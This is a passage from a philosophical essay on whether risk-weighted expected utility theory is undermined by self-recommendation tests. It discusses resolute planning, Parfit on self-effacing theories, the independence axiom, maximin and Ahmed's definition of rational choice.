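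If an agent plans for many decisions, gives no single one a positive probability, and has a smooth risk function, her best strategy maximises expected utility for some set of utilities. No set of utilities allows strict preferences for both 1A and 2B over their alternatives, so her strategy can't pick both when she has those preferences. A resolute agent who made her plans long ago, with a very wide range of decisions in mind, therefore won't make the choices that REU was meant to justify. She can make them only if she starts planning when she is already fairly confident that she will face one of the two Allais decisions.

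It therefore matters a lot when the agent makes her plan. Buchak mentions that a resolute agent could follow her initial preferences or a compromise between the preferences of all her successive selves, but Buchak doesn't choose between these options. She also describes David Gauthier's more limited view, on which an agent should normally be foresighted, and resolute only when foresight would leave her selves with something they all like less than an available alternative. This view would let the agent in Briggs's case collect her bonus, but it wouldn't help the investor, whose later self is happy to take the risky investment.

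On the resolute view, REU becomes only a theory of plans. The risk function still matters, since it makes the agent plan more cautiously. But when she faces a choice, she can't work out what to do by applying the formula to her options. She needs to know what she planned, or would have planned, and what else she then thought might happen.

### Whether requiring a pick conflicts with forbidding the strategy

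A foresighted defender of REU doesn't have to give up this much if the arguments for rejecting self-undermining theories fail. The second step in the argument from correctness is the weak one. REU forbids the investor to tell her broker to pick the risky investment, but requires her to pick it when she faces the choice herself. She makes these two choices at different times, when different outcomes are still possible. If she tells the broker to pick the safe investment, but he falls ill and she picks the risky one herself, she has followed REU both times.

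The step from "the theory forbids this strategy" to "it is irrational to pick as the theory recommends" depends on the assumption that a strategy can't be worse than another unless one of its picks is worse. This is true in expected utility theory because the theory adds up one term for each decision. It is false under REU, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether it ought to be true.

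Buchak answered a similar complaint in her reply to Pettigrew and Briggs. Briggs imagined someone deciding whether to buy a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping. An expected utility maximiser can simplify the problem by replacing all the outcomes in which the yogurt is cursed with their average. A follower of REU generally can't, because the value of one part of a gamble depends on the rest. Buchak replies that on her view only outcomes and whole acts have a fixed value, so an objection begs the question if it assumes that the parts do too. A strategy's choice in one possible decision is such a part. The coin toss is better than the sure unit as part of Ann's plan, although it is worse on its own.

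Buchak also shows that the dependence has limits. If every outcome in one group is at least as bad as every outcome in the other, as with the cursed and uncursed yogurts, the agent can evaluate each group separately, as long as the probabilities of the groups stay the same. Ann's 10 units are better than anything she could get from the choice, so raising them to 100 would not change her plan, and tossing would still be better by about 0.19. But if she got nothing instead of the 10 units, that outcome would rank lowest, and she would plan as Beth does. Buchak accepts that REU makes decisions harder to simplify. Someone with a broker, for example, can't write the instructions for one decision without thinking about all the others.

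Pettigrew and colleagues similarly defend E-Admissibility, which requires agents to coordinate their picks. They suggest that a reason to reject a strategy need not be a reason to reject any of the options it picks. A defender of REU can fairly ask why she can't say the same. They could answer that E-Admissibility normally permits at least one strategy that follows it, so an agent can satisfy it both in advance and when the choice arises, while REU sometimes permits no such strategy. This gives anyone who wants a single plan for both occasions a reason to prefer E-Admissibility, but it doesn't make REU's two recommendations contradictory.

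It is also unclear which theory REU is supposed to forbid. Buchak claims that everyone should maximise REU with their own risk function. A proxy with r(p) = p⁸ would value the risky investment at about 0.93 and pick the safe one, so the investor could appoint him knowing that he was perfectly rational by Buchak's standards. Such a proxy isn't always available. For example, no risk function leads someone to pick both B and D, so an agent who wants those picks needs a proxy who doesn't follow REU with her credences at all.

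### Parfit on theories that tell us not to follow them

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a theory can be true even if it implies that we should not follow it. In one of his examples, taken from Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug was rational, though what the man does under its influence is irrational. A theory can consistently imply both, because these are different acts.

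If Parfit is right, it can be irrational to remain someone who follows the correct theory. Pettigrew and colleagues can accept this. The drug helps because the robber responds to what sort of person he is facing, so being rational has bad effects apart from the choices it leads to. Their test excludes such effects because it evaluates a strategy only by the options it picks. Parfit's example shows that step 4 needs a qualification, but it doesn't explain why REU fails when the qualification is met.

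A closer comparison is Parfit's discussion of theories that defeat their own aims even when people follow them successfully. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better for himself by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if neither is. Parfit thought that this didn't refute the theory that each person should do what is best for himself, because that theory is about what each should do, not what they should do together. A defender of REU who takes the time-slice view can say the same about a person's successive selves. On this view, REU is meant to guide the earlier self's choice of instructions and the later self's choice of investment, not how the two act as a team.

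This seems to me the most consistent way to defend REU as a guide to single choices. It requires the agent to think of her future choices much as she thinks of other people's. Someone who finds that unbelievable and thinks one agent makes all her choices over time will expect the correct theory to give her one answer about what to pick if the choice arises.

### Independence again

In his 2023 draft, Pettigrew describes a stalemate in which one person finds it more obvious that the Allais choices are rational, and another finds it more obvious that independence is true. He meant his test to get past this stalemate without begging the question.

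A continuous theory that ranks every gamble fails the test in some case if it violates independence. Requiring such a theory always to pass the test therefore amounts to requiring independence, so a defender of the Allais choices may suspect that Pettigrew has only renamed the principle.

An argument begs the question if nobody who doubted its conclusion would have a reason to accept its premises. It isn't enough that the premises entail the conclusion, since that is true of every valid argument. Here the premise has some independent appeal. People who have never thought about mixing gambles would probably agree that they want a proxy who chooses as they would, at least if he shares their information and aims. But they may change their minds once they hear how Ann's plan differs from Beth's. A defender of REU can say that the premise, like the claim that free evidence is always welcome, sounded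 right until she noticed what caution implies.

A defender of REU may also find this argument familiar. Hammond assumed that an agent should end up with the same prospects whether she chooses in advance or step by step. Defenders of foresighted choice had already rejected that assumption, and the investor is another agent who violates it. Pettigrew and colleagues acknowledge that their cases are formally related to Hammond's. Their argument adds that the agent's own theory ranks one strategy above another. But REU does not include the principle that a theory must not recommend picks that conflict with this ranking. The critique needs that principle to conclude that the agent's theory is false, and she may not accept it.

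The calculations with many possible decisions show that the conflict is common, at least in simple decisions, and that it doesn't depend on numbers copied from Allais. But whether a common conflict is a defect still depends on the same principle.

### What passing is worth

Maximin passes the test for any set of possible decisions, but it is hard to defend. *Self-recommending decision theories* points out that it prefers £1 for certain to a gamble with a 99% chance of £10 trillion and a 1% chance of 99p. Because maximin ignores probabilities, it also permits an agent to choose a gamble with the same prizes as another but worse chances of the better ones. REU never permits that, and with any moderate risk function it prefers the £10 trillion gamble to the certain £1.

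This is consistent with Pettigrew's view that failing the test is enough to make a theory irrational, and that passing it is not enough to make one rational. It does, however, limit how far the test supports expected utility theory. The conclusion that we should maximise expected utility also requires von Neumann and Morgenstern's other conditions, and maximin violates one of them, continuity. A theory that meets those conditions and always passes the test also satisfies independence, so by their theorem it must maximise expected utility for some set of utilities. Someone who rejects maximin because it is so extreme, and not because it violates continuity, might reasonably care more about avoiding extreme choices than about passing the test.

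Ahmed proposes a related requirement in *Rational choice*. He defines an agent's dispositions to choose as rational if and only if no sequence of choices could lead her to an outcome she wouldn't have chosen from all those available at the beginning. Suppose she can eat at a restaurant that serves egg, ham or tuna sandwiches, or at one that serves ham sandwiches, tuna sandwiches or salad. If she would choose only salad from the combined menu but goes to the first restaurant, her choice of means has frustrated her end.

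Ahmed wants to define irrationality so that an irrational person has a reason to change that she can appreciate herself. He describes a guest who thinks one glass of wine would be ideal, but who always prefers more wine to less when choosing between two amounts. At a party she can refuse the first glass, or accept it and then decide whether to have a second. If she accepts the first, she will take the second, so she ends up with none or two. If the host offers beforehand to limit her to one glass, and she can foresee her own choices, she will accept. Ahmed takes her wish to bypass her own choices as a sign that something is wrong with them, much as Pettigrew and colleagues do with the investor.

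Ahmed first states the definition for choices without uncertainty. One natural way to extend it is to treat whole gambles as outcomes, and then the investor fails. At the beginning she would choose the gamble that gives her a million whatever happens, but her later choice gives her the other gamble. As with the guest, only her own choice prevents her from getting what she wanted. But the guest has a fixed opinion about which of the three amounts is best, whereas the investor's ranking of the two investments changes when she learns that the choice has arisen. Someone who accepts REU will say that it should change.

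The requirement is also weak, since it allows some circular preferences. Ahmed describes a person who will accept one volt of pain for two dollars, and then another volt for another two dollars, but who would rather have neither pain nor money than two volts and four dollars. If she would take any of these three outcomes when all of them are on offer, no sequence of choices among them can leave her with one she would have refused, so she is rational on Ahmed's definition. Most decision theorists, including Buchak, would call her irrational.
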